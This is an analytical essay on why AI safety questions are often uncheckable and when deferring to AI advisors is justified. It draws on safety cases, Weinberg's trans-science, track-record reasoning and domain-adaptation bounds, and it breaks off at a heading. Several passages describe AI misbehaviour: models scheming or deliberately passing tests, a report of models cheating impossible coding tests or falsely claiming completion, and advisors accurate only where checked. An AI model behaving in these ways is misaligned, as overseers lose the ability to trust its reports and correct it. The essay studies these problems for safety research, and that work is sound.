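# What Makes a Frontier AI Safety Question Uncheckable

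## What it takes to check an answer about AI safety

A question about AI safety is uncheckable if the people responsible for a decision cannot confirm the answer before they have to act on it. Developers of advanced AI systems face many such questions because they want to know how a system will behave in situations they cannot safely create. As AI systems improve, developers have more reason to ask other AI systems these questions. An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult about whether another AI system or a plan is safe. Deference means acting on the advisor's judgment without being able to confirm it independently. Whether deference is reasonable seems to depend a good deal on why nobody can check the answer.

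Take a laboratory that has trained a new model and wants it to work as a researcher inside the company for a year. The model would write code, run experiments and help to build the next model. The laboratory asks an AI advisor whether this is safe, and the advisor's answer is yes. That answer bundles together at least five others:

- Would the model misuse access it has never had, such as the credentials to the company's whole computing cluster?
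- Will the model and its successors still be under human control in ten years?
- Is the chance that it causes a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 per year?
- Is the advisor's supporting argument, which runs to thousands of pages, sound?
- Is a risk of that size worth taking?

The laboratory cannot settle any of these by the date on which it has to decide, and the obstacle is different each time.

### Safety cases and the proposal to defer

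A laboratory could defend such a decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers might adopt the method, which six British industries already used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both draw on the 2024 paper's definition. In that paper's scheme, the developer states what it wants to deploy, where and for how long, and lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable. Use inside the company counts as deployment. The developer then argues that the probability of a catastrophe over that period stays below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

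Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. The laboratory could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, and show that the model fails the relevant test tasks even after being trained to pass them. If the model has the ability, the laboratory could point to controls such as monitoring. If the controls might not hold, it could argue that the model is trustworthy because it has behaved as intended in many different tests and will continue to do so. Or it could defer to credible AI advisors that judge the model safe and are at least as reliable as the humans who would otherwise decide.

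Clymer and colleagues include deference because they expect developers to move through the four arguments in that order as AI systems become more powerful, until the systems and their surroundings are too complex for people to assess unaided. They also give a more hopeful reason. Making very powerful AI do what its developers intend may be extremely difficult, but people need only build systems about as competent and trustworthy as themselves and let those systems do the rest of the work. Regulators, after all, already treat the judgment of human experts as evidence.

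The argument requires that the advisors can judge at least as well as human decision-makers, and that they do so whenever they can. Clymer and colleagues think the first condition should be easy to verify by watching the advisors show expertise, good judgment and calibration (a match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen). For the second, one of their suggestions is to consult several advisors. If all of them call the model safe, they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way unless they are feigning good behaviour, which the developers rule out by other means.

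This route works only if the tasks on which developers defer to the advisors are not too different from the tasks on which they tested them. The paper concedes that "deference is most useful when developers can't evaluate tasks on their own". Its example is an advisor asked whether thousands of pages of research show that a system is safe. The paper proposes going in small steps, with trusted weaker systems helping to build slightly stronger ones, so that no single step takes developers far from what they have tested. That may narrow the gap, but somebody still has to judge whether each step was small enough. The supposedly easy condition has the same problem, since people can observe an advisor's competence only on tasks where they can tell good answers from bad.

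Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The post also allows for partial deference, in which people rely on AI for some tasks and keep others for themselves. The laboratory is asking only for partial deference, but its request still faces the difficulty that Redwood Research considers central, which is that the most important tasks are open-ended and people cannot check the output effectively.

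### The requirements for a check

Many questions about the new model are easy to check. For example, the laboratory may want to know how many of forty intrusion exercises the model can solve. The security team runs the model on the exercises, scores it by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, and has a result by the end of the week. If the advisor predicted that the model would solve thirty and it solved twelve, the advisor was wrong.

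A question is checkable if people can score its answer by an agreed standard, with tolerable effort and expense, before anyone must rely on it. The situation in question has to occur, and the result has to arrive before the decision. There must also be enough cases to support the conclusion, someone who can recognise a right answer, and agreement among the people concerned on what counts as one. Each of the laboratory's five questions fails to meet one of these requirements.

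The question about new access cannot be checked while the laboratory withholds the credentials, because any answer is a claim about what would happen under conditions that do not exist. The laboratory could hand over the credentials and watch, but then it would be running the risk in order to measure it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general feature of research on whether AI systems have the aims their developers intended. Nobody can safely place a system where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty test results or signals from inside the network, and then have to judge how much the proxies mean.

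The answer about control in ten years will come too late, since the laboratory has to decide this month. Postponing the decision would not help much, because most of the successors do not exist yet and the present decision affects what they turn out to be.

Checking the 1-in-10,000 figure would take far more cases than the laboratory will ever have. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the probability of a year without one is 99.99%. If the chance is a hundred times higher, that probability is still 99%. The laboratory would therefore learn almost nothing about the figure from a year without a catastrophe.

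The advisor's long argument is all there to read, and nothing about it lies in the future or in an untried setting, but the laboratory has no reader who can tell whether it is sound. People can go through some chapters and repeat some calculations, but the conclusion also depends on how the chapters fit together. Bowkis and colleagues add that arguments about much more capable systems may come to rely on concepts that humans cannot follow, in which case extra reading time would not be enough.

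Even if every other answer were certain, and everyone knew that the chance of harm was exactly 1 in 10,000, well-informed people could still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. They might weigh the possible benefits differently, or disagree because the people who would profit are not the people who would bear most of the risk. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, which seems sensible, but no experiment can determine how low to set them.

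Most real questions face more than one obstacle. Whether control would last ten years, for instance, also depends on how the model behaves with access it has never had. Each question is matched to the obstacle that would remain if the laboratory could remove the others.

### Trans-science

Nuclear power regulators faced most of these obstacles half a century ago. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can state in scientific terms but cannot answer with science.

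Weinberg's leading example concerned low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that American standards then permitted, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that increase directly at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. At 60% confidence it would take 195 million, which is also impractical. Weinberg also pointed out that no finite experiment can prove a substance or a dose harmless. An experiment that finds no effect shows only that there is probably none, or none large enough to detect.

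Weinberg's other main case was reactor accidents. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophe at around one in ten million per reactor per year by tracing the ways components could fail and combining the known failure rates. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could test them by running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years, and nobody had proof that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

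Weinberg distinguished three senses in which a question can go beyond science. The answer may cost too much to obtain, as with the mice. The subject may vary too much for reliable prediction, as when President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban crisis. Or the question may concern what is valuable rather than what is true. His remarks on engineering cover more of the obstacles on the laboratory's list. Engineers cannot test a full-scale prototype of a huge dam under the exact conditions it will meet, and if a structure is to last a hundred years, they will not wait for weaknesses to show before designing the next one. Only one obstacle, an argument that no reader can assess, has no real counterpart in his essay. Weinberg relied on criticism by qualified scientists to sort good results from bad, and he had no reason to imagine technical work that none of them could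 assess.

Two of Weinberg's practical suggestions also apply to AI safety. One is to change the technology until the hard question matters less. Reactor designers cut emissions to a hundredth of the old limit or lower, which made the dispute over that limit much less important. Similarly, the laboratory could withhold the cluster credentials for the whole year, so that it would not need to predict how the model would use them. The other suggestion is to hear opposing experts in a formal procedure, with cross-examination. Weinberg thought this a poor way to settle scientific questions, which depend on the experts' competence. On trans-scientific questions, he argued, a witness's credibility matters at least as much. A laboratory that cannot assess its advisor's argument is in much the same position, and has to consider the advisor's candor as well as its ability.

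### Neighbouring ideas

In a letter also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader of *Minerva*, the journal that published the essay, found the idea useful but thought it conflated questions that the institutions of science can never answer with those they cannot answer yet. This distinction matters less to the laboratory than the date of the decision, because a question that researchers will settle in ten years is as uncheckable this month as one they will never settle.

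An uncheckable question is therefore different from one whose answer is unknown. Nobody knows how many of the forty exercises the model will solve until the security team runs them, but the question is checkable. An uncheckable answer may be correct, and there may even be good evidence for it, but the people who must decide cannot confirm it in time.

Other answers could be checked, but nobody has done it. For example, if the advisor reports that a safeguard stopped 1,988 of 2,000 simulated attacks, someone could check the log in an hour. Repeating every experiment behind the report might take a team of engineers half a year. The more time and money a check takes, the closer the answer comes to being uncheckable, because the definition requires a check that takes a tolerable amount of both. What is tolerable depends on the stakes. A laboratory that won't spend half a year checking a product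 feature perhaps should spend it checking a risk of catastrophe. If time and money would settle a question, a developer who calls it uncheckable may only be unwilling to spend them.

Whether a question can be checked also depends on who is deciding. A specialist in encryption may quickly find an error that a company's board would miss, and an outside regulator without access to the model cannot repeat tests that the laboratory's own staff run every day. Bowkis and colleagues want to use this gap in experiments where non-experts do a task with an AI system's help and experts judge how well they did. In an actual decision, the people deciding can often simply consult an expert. Deferring to an AI advisor becomes hard to avoid only when no expert is available.

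### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and conceptual research

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute follow the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about what a research paper implies.

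A task is hard to check when it has no clear criteria and human judgment about it is systematically flawed. The paper calls these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A lack of clear criteria is not enough on its own. Most people would struggle to write rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but they can tell when there is one. In contrast, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Physicists could correct this mistake because later experiments exposed it and nothing terrible had happened in the meantime, but a laboratory that wrongly judges its model safe may not get that chance.

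Work that looks precise can also depend on fuzzy judgments. An automated search for bad behaviour in the new model may produce a failure rate, but that rate depends on decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. The laboratory can confirm that the rate was calculated correctly without confirming that those decisions were sound.

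The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, researchers try to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers interpret experiments and argue over them, but new experiments and formal methods keep informing the argument. In conceptual research, people think, argue, and come to a view without either kind of help, and they never get a result that shows who was right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism.

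The definition depends on how the work can be evaluated, not on how much abstract thought went into it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so it falls outside the category. Carlsmith thinks much AI safety research is normal science, and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, given humanity's record in the empirical sciences. The record in conceptual fields looks much weaker, with widespread and lasting disagreements. A safety case is at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many separate results into one estimate of risk. The advisor's long argument could consist almost entirely of sound experiments and still go wrong in combining their results.

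### Finding a flaw and finding none

In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a further difficulty with asking an AI system whether an analysis lacks some key idea. If the system names a missing idea, Wentworth can usually confirm that it is missing, but there is nothing comparable to confirm if the system reports that the analysis looks good (LessWrong, *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*).

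Wentworth had just come across an example in neuroscience, where sources disagreed about how long neurons take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals. Some gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The shorter figure came from measuring how fast the chemical clears from the gap between two neurons and assuming that it clears mainly by reabsorption. Others can examine that assumption once somebody points it out, but a reviewer who missed it and approved the paper would have given them nothing to examine.

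Carlsmith replied that, provided the AI system is not deliberately holding ideas back, developers face a similar problem everywhere. When they ask AI systems for better ways to build models, they can test the suggestions they get without knowing which ones they missed. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the exchange, suggested lower bars, including that the system should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. These answers are fair for research, where a missed idea usually only slows a developer's progress. They help less with the laboratory's decision, because one overlooked route to catastrophe can make the whole safety case wrong, however many other routes the advisor examined correctly. Matching the human standard also helps little if humans would have overlooked that route too.

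Safety cases depend heavily on claims that nothing has been overlooked. To argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, testers must first think of the ways it might, and Clymer and colleagues accept that testers are unlikely to think of them all. A computer can confirm that every step of a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to judge whether the premises leave out anything important about the model or the company around it.

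Clymer and colleagues recommend that evaluators read each safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. This makes good use of the asymmetry, because others can examine each flaw the experts report. Once the experts have no more objections, the laboratory has to decide how likely it is that they missed a flaw, and it can judge that only by how good they are at finding flaws. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to judging the output itself. One obvious source of evidence for it is a track record, meaning an advisor's scored answers on checkable questions. If an advisor has caught nearly all the flaws in arguments whose flaws people already knew, the laboratory has some reason to think a new argument is sound when the advisor finds no flaws in it. How much reason depends on whether the flaws nobody knows about are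 like the ones the advisor has caught before.

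## When past accuracy counts as evidence about unchecked answers

Suppose the laboratory's advisor has reviewed 1,000 safety arguments, half of them with flaws that engineers had planted, and judged 980 correctly. It now reports that the long argument for the new model is sound. To treat those 980 answers as support for this one, the laboratory has to accept four premises:

1. The advisor was accurate on the checkable questions.
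2. The unchecked questions draw on the same ability.
3. The advisor applies that ability in the same way to both sets.
4. "Correct" means the same thing in both sets.

If all four premises hold, the advisor is probably accurate on the unchecked questions too. Premises 2 to 4 spell out the transfer premise, the assumption that accuracy on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski's argument that people do best to adopt outright the view of a human authority who is reliably right more often than they are, since any compromise gives weight to the less accurate judgment. Lange thinks this goes too far for AI, partly because users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. Lange instead treats the system's answer as one reason among others. Users would withhold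 or revisit deference when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system may not have considered.

The condition about validated domains matters most here, and it depends on how broadly we define a domain. If a domain includes only the kinds of question that people have checked, no uncheckable question qualifies for deference, but the laboratory's question clearly belongs to a domain as broad as "reviewing safety arguments". The premises about ability, application and correctness would be the justification for the broader definition.

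### A human reviewer and an AI reviewer

Imagine that the laboratory also hires a human reviewer, an engineer who has spent twenty years assessing chemical plants.

The AI advisor has a much more informative record than the engineer. The engineer may have reviewed sixty plants, but the fact that a plant never exploded is weak evidence that the review was right. The laboratory can give an AI advisor thousands of questions, log every answer and repeat the test on an identical copy. However, the advisor may have seen the answers in its training data, and developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test may end up with one that is good only at that test. Redwood Research suggests checking for this with a second set of tests, different enough from the set that guided the adjustments.

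We have better reason to think that old and new questions draw on the same ability when the engineer answers them than when an AI system does. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. Employers have long experience of how well such skills carry over to new questions in people, but much less experience of this in AI systems. Redwood Research adds that developers may vary the properties of these systems more widely than the same properties vary among humans. Bowkis and colleagues expect some AI mistakes to look very different from human ones. For instance, a research agent might write a test for scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and save it as "scheming_test.py", where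 the model under test could read the name. A human researcher able to write the test would be unlikely to choose such a revealing name.

AI systems do well on some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, although much of their training uses tasks with answers that a computer can verify. Bowkis and colleagues do not accept this as evidence that training on verifiable tasks carries over to other tasks. People can usually recognise good writing, so developers can train for it with human feedback. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how well AI systems do on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

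Someone with the right ability may still not apply it consistently. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The companies may have sponsored better drugs, so bias need not explain the whole difference, but it seems unlikely that their researchers were that much worse at recognising a bad drug.

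AI systems also behave differently when the situation changes. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An advisor that cannot tell whether a long argument is sound could similarly give a confident verdict, even if it never deliberately behaves differently when it expects no check.

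One easily overlooked premise is that "correct" means the same thing in the test and in the real case. In the advisor's test, a correct review found the planted flaw, or reported none where the engineers had planted none. In the real case, a correct review must find any flaw that could hide a catastrophe, including kinds that no engineer would have thought to plant. The human reviewer presumably understands that the job is to prevent accidents, but the AI advisor may have learned only to match the answer key. Redwood Research warns that developers who train or select a model by human judgment may get one that approximates that judgment, including its errors. Such an advisor would score very well on cases the graders judged correctly but repeat their mistakes on the rest.

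### Two hypotheses and one record

A small calculation shows why a longer record may not help. Suppose the laboratory is considering two hypotheses. The advisor is either right on every question (general accuracy) or right only on questions whose answers people check (checked-only accuracy). Checked-only accuracy does not require bad intent, because developers may have corrected only the mistakes they could see. Based on what it knows about the advisor's training, the laboratory gives general accuracy a 90% chance and checked-only accuracy a 10% chance.

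By Bayes' rule, the laboratory should multiply these odds by the probability of the evidence under general accuracy divided by its probability under checked-only accuracy. Every checked answer would be correct under either hypothesis, so this ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 90 to 10 after one correct answer and after 10,000.

A record can still be valuable because the laboratory also has to consider that the advisor might be mediocre. Suppose it starts with a 45% chance of general accuracy, a 5% chance of checked-only accuracy and a 50% chance that the advisor gets only nine in ten answers right. After 20 correct answers in a row, the chance of general accuracy rises to about 80%. After 100 it is almost exactly 90%, and it stays there however many more correct answers follow. The early answers all but rule out mediocrity, but later ones can't distinguish general accuracy from checked-only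 accuracy, because both would produce the same correct answers on checked questions.

Developers can train a model reliably only where they can score its answers, so the mistakes that training could remove from an AI advisor are roughly those on questions people can check. That is a reason to take checked-only accuracy seriously, though it hardly settles whether 10% is the right figure. The same reasoning doesn't undermine every track record. A bridge that has carried traffic for forty years might be strong only until today, but people rightly ignore that possibility because nothing they know about bridges makes today special.

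Evidence can change the odds between the two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, and it doesn't have to consist of answers. In one of Goldman's examples, a person sits in a parked car with closed eyes and listens to someone describe the make and colour of passing cars. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. Similarly, finding out how an advisor reaches its answers could matter more than seeing another 10,000 of them.

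### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general result about a simpler version of the problem. A program learns to classify items from one source, such as one group's email, and then has to classify items from another. For yes-or-no questions, the following limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

E(new) ≤ E(old) + ½D + 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

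E(new) is the program's error rate on the new questions, and E(old) is its error rate on the old ones. E(old) is an advisor's track record.

D measures the distance between the old questions and the new ones. Two rules that the program could have learned may disagree more often on one set than on the other. D is twice the largest gap between those two rates of disagreement for any pair of rules. Researchers can estimate D without knowing any correct answers, because it depends only on the questions and the possible rules. In practice, they approximate it by training another program to tell old questions from new ones. The better that program does, the further apart the two sets are.

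The square-root term accounts for the sampling error in estimating D from m questions from each set, and it shrinks as m grows. The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. A more flexible set of rules requires larger samples.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new questions that any single available rule can achieve. If λ is large, no available rule does well on both sets, and we have little reason to expect success on one to carry over to the other.

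Suppose the advisor's error rate on old questions is 2%, ½D is 10%, λ is 3%, and the samples are large enough to ignore the square-root term. The advisor will then be wrong on at most 15% of the new questions. If λ is 40% instead, the limit is 52%, which is higher than the error rate from tossing a coin. The true error rate could still be low, but the laboratory could not infer that from the theorem.

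Researchers can measure the old error rate and approximate the distance, but to estimate λ they need correct answers to the new questions. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those answers would not need to rely on the old questions. They tested the theory on Amazon reviews, where they could neglect λ because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for every product, so one rule can do well on all of them. They trained programs to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews of products such as books and DVDs, then tested them on clothing reviews. As the theory suggests, the programs made more errors when the products they had learned from were more distant from clothing. But for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above ½, so the bound gave no useful numerical guarantee.

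The paper also covers how to combine many old answers with a few new ones. In a calculation with figures close to those for the reviews, once a program had about 3,130 correct answers to new questions, it did better to ignore the old answers, even if it had infinitely many of them.

Suppose one rule is right everywhere, and another is right on every old question and wrong on every new one. The two never disagree on the old questions and always disagree on the new ones, so ½D is 1 and the theorem's bound allows an error rate of 100%. To get a useful limit, the laboratory would need a reason to exclude rules of the second type from those the advisor could have learned, which is the same judgment it made about the two hypotheses when it chose odds of 90 to 10. The theorem also concerns average error over many questions from the same source, but the laboratory has one argument to assess and cannot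 offset a mistake about it with good answers elsewhere.

### How novices judge experts

People without access to the answers have always had to decide which experts to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement among other experts, assessments by others in the field (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these.

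According to Goldman, a novice who cannot judge an answer when it is given may be able to judge it later, because the novice's position can change. For example, ordinary people in 2000 could only have guessed whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If novices see the same person repeatedly get such statements right in advance, they can infer that this person has some special way of knowing.

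The astronomer makes the prediction when none of the novices can check it, so a good record is evidence against the hypothesis that the astronomer is accurate only when the audience can check on the spot. It is not evidence against the hypothesis that the astronomer is accurate only about things that eventually become obvious. Forecasting tournaments have the same limit. Hardly anyone would take this second hypothesis seriously for eclipses, because astronomers use the same theory of orbits for next year's eclipse as for one a century away. That shared theory supports the premise that both questions draw on the same ability.

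Many fields have no such theory. *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, which applies Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science to expertise, argues that Goldman's five criteria work well as a rule of thumb in fields with a "normal science", where researchers share a dominant framework, but are unusable elsewhere. This objection is serious for AI safety, where thoughtful researchers disagree about basic questions. If both sides of such a dispute expected the same test results, an advisor's correct predictions of those results don't show which side to believe.

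Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts. Watson is replying to a different proposal, that someone has expert authority only if the public regards them as an expert, but the worry also applies to track records. A novice can confirm an eclipse without knowing whether skill at predicting eclipses is relevant to a claim about the origin of the solar system. Similarly, the laboratory's managers can count the planted flaws the advisor found, but it may take an expert in safety arguments to tell whether those flaws resemble the ones that matter.

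The laboratory also cannot assume that more advisors mean more evidence. Suppose an advisor with a good record calls a model safe, and a second advisor agrees. Goldman shows that the second verdict adds no evidence if the second advisor was as likely to agree with a mistaken verdict as with a correct one. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. Copies of one AI model, or different models with similar training, may have a similar problem.

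### Training proxies and true tasks

Developers run into the same difficulty when they train an advisor. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which developers want a model to perform, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that learns to predict these results may well learn something about what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests do not reliably measure honesty, the model could become excellent at predicting their results and still be unable to design a better test.

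More generally, they object that nobody can directly measure whether skill carries over from the proxy to the true task without evaluating performance on the true task. They see two ways forward. Researchers could understand how models generalise well enough to predict whether skill will carry over, or get better at evaluating the true task, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge.

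The objection has less force when evaluation is possible but takes a lot of work. If a team needs half a year to check one of the advisor's reports properly, the laboratory could wait until the advisor has written them all, then choose a few at random and check those. Even a small sample would be direct evidence about the true task. If no amount of effort would produce an answer in time, the laboratory can't check even a sample and has to use substitutes.

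### Stand-in tests

A stand-in test has an answer the testers know, but is built to resemble a question whose answer nobody knows. In one kind, experts score what novices produce with an AI system's help. Bowkis and colleagues propose this mainly as a way to compare oversight methods, but it also shows how accurate a system is when its users cannot catch its mistakes.

They also propose using research that people finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Testers could give the model the notes, documents and code from partway through a project, then compare its next steps with those the human researchers took. Weaker models with earlier cutoffs would allow more of these tests, because more research has been finished since those cutoffs. Redwood Research suggests going further and training a model only on data up to a much earlier date. In principle, testers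 could then ask a model trained only on data up to 1880 whether the aether exists, and see whether its answer was more accurate than its sources.

Redwood Research also suggests testing whether a model can reproduce or improve on unpublished conceptual research, such as work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. This work may be closer than physics to what developers want advisors to do, but its findings are a less reliable standard for grading answers. The "known answer" may be only what one group concluded, and a model that disagrees could be right.

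In a third approach, developers would train a series of models with progressively weaker oversight and measure how behaviour changes on harder tasks. They might train three versions of an advisor with graders who spend an hour, ten minutes or a minute on each answer, then have experts spend a week checking each answer from all three. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% to 90% as the grading improves, the advisor depends heavily on the quality of its graders, which is a reason to doubt its answers to questions that no grader can handle. If accuracy is close to 90% for all three, there is more reason to hope that it would remain high on those questions. Experiments in which weak models supervise stronger ones rest on similar reasoning.

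Redwood Research would like a graph showing how AI behaviour varies with how hard tasks are to check, how long they take and how good the oversight was in training, but it does not expect such clean results. It therefore looks for training methods whose results hardly depend on the quality of oversight. This seems wiser than relying on the exact shape of a curve far beyond the last measurement. Redwood is less worried about task length. If AI systems were going to work unsupervised for some months, developers could run a trial lasting a fifth of that time and would have to extrapolate only by a factor of five. The harder problem is that people might need years to check the trial's output.

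All these tests are more informative when the advisor fails. If it does badly on finished research, the laboratory has good reason not to trust it on similar unfinished research. Success supports the transfer premise only as far as the stand-ins resemble the real question in relevant ways, and somebody has to judge that resemblance without knowing the real answer. Redwood Research also assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by other means, since a scheming model could deliberately pass the tests.

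The earlier calculation put the odds that the advisor is generally accurate at 90 to 10. The 10 can be divided into 6 for the possibility that the advisor is accurate only on the kinds of question in its training, and 4 for the possibility that it is accurate only on questions that humans eventually answer. Suppose the laboratory now sets ten yes-or-no questions from finished research, unlike anything in the training, and the advisor gets all of them right. The 6 almost disappears, because an advisor that was guessing would do this about once in 1,024 attempts. The 4 is unchanged, so the chance of general accuracy rises from 90% to about 96%.

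Testing a model on more questions from finished research cannot raise confidence in its unchecked answers much further, because people have already answered all of those questions. Nobody can build a test question from a problem that defeated everyone who tried it, or from one that nobody has noticed, and the safety argument for a new model may depend on such a problem.

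## Claims about conditions that were never tested

While the laboratory withholds the cluster credentials from its new model, it cannot check whether the model would misuse them. How much a good record supports the advisor's answer depends on exactly what the advisor claims and why nobody has tested the model with the credentials.

### Predictions, conditions and interventions

A prediction is a statement about what will happen, such as that the model will cause no security incident next year. A conditional forecast covers only cases where some condition holds, such as that one in fifty companies whose models have full credentials will have an incident. A claim about an intervention is about what would happen if somebody created the condition, such as the advisor's claim that handing over the credentials would be harmless. A counterfactual about the past is about what would have happened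 if somebody had acted differently, for example if the laboratory had given last year's model the credentials.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a forecasting benchmark set in a computer game, distinguishes between a prediction, P(Y), a conditional forecast, P(Y | X), and a claim about an intervention, P(Y | do(X)). The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose fifty companies have given a model full credentials and one has had an incident. If they did so only after months of checks, the 2% rate partly reflects those checks. A company that skipped the checks could face a much higher risk, even though 2% was an accurate conditional forecast.

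For a counterfactual about the past, we also have to consider what actually happened. If last year's model worked for twelve months without the credentials and twice tried to steal them, it was probably more likely than the average model to misuse them if given access.

People can score a prediction once its date arrives, a conditional forecast if its condition is met, and a claim about an intervention if someone carries it out. Nobody can directly score a counterfactual about the past. If the laboratory withholds the credentials, the advisor's claim about handing them over also becomes counterfactual, because its condition was never met.

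### One observed history

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called the underlying difficulty the "fundamental problem of causal inference". To find the effect of the credentials on one model in one year, we would have to compare the same year with and without them, but we can observe only one. Holland described two ways around this. Scientists can assume that two things are alike, treat them differently and compare the results. Or they can treat some members of a large group and not others, and settle for the average effect.

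Claims about what would have happened otherwise are hard to test in history. In *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, a 2019 interview by 80,000 Hours, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gives the example of Ronald Reagan and the end of the Cold War. Conservatives tend to find it obvious that the Cold War would have continued without Reagan, while liberals find it equally obvious that the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway. Both sides can keep their view indefinitely. Tetlock compares this to running a clinical trial and making up the data for the control group. An AI lab does something similar if it reviews an incident and concludes, without testing, that a second reviewer would have prevented it.

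AI developers are much better placed than historians. They can make two identical copies of a model, restore a saved conversation and change one line of it. If the model's answers vary at random, developers can run each version a thousand times. This largely solves Holland's problem for conditions that developers can set up, but some conditions are impossible or too dangerous to set up.

### Untried conditions and dangerous ones

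Some conditions haven't been tested but could be. Perhaps nobody has checked whether the new model still follows the security rules when its instructions are in Welsh. The security team can test this in an afternoon, and the advisor's guess then becomes part of its track record.

Other conditions would be safe to test, but developers can't create them yet. Carlsmith's examples include an AI system that is much more intelligent and a world where someone has genuinely cured cancer. Developers may also have too few cases to learn from, for instance if each task takes many months.

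The hardest conditions to test are those too dangerous to try. Carlsmith calls the problem they create "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only on safe inputs, but they need it to behave well on dangerous ones, which are situations where it could successfully turn against them. If they test this directly and lose control, they don't get a second attempt.

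Carlsmith thinks confidence about untested conditions is still possible. He is quite sure that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers have also succeeded at difficult things, such as the moon landing, on the first attempt that mattered.

Bob has no record on this question, so trust in him rests on other evidence. Carlsmith knows him well, and we all know a good deal about how people treat their friends, including the many who have had opportunities to harm them. For a new AI model, there is no comparable history of similar systems that could have seized control and chose not to. Carlsmith adds that developers may misjudge the model's behaviour even on safe inputs, that it may work against their tests, and that they understand little of what goes on inside it. A claim about an untested condition can still be well supported, but in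 Bob's case the support comes from knowing why he acts as he does.

Developers have a large advantage over anyone assessing a person because they can try a system on an enormous range of safe inputs and, when they find worrying behaviour, vary the input until they isolate the cause. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may soon undergo far more behavioural testing than the people we most need to trust. But he distinguishes understanding an AI system as well as we understand people from understanding it well enough to expose it to a catastrophic option, and the second standard is the one that matters.

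If the laboratory handed over the credentials and nothing went wrong, that would be meaningful evidence that its methods work, but they would still be untested under the next set of dangerous conditions. Safe tests also become scarcer as systems become more capable. Even a long conversation with a superintelligence might be dangerous if it were good enough at manipulation.

### The limits of a finite set of tests

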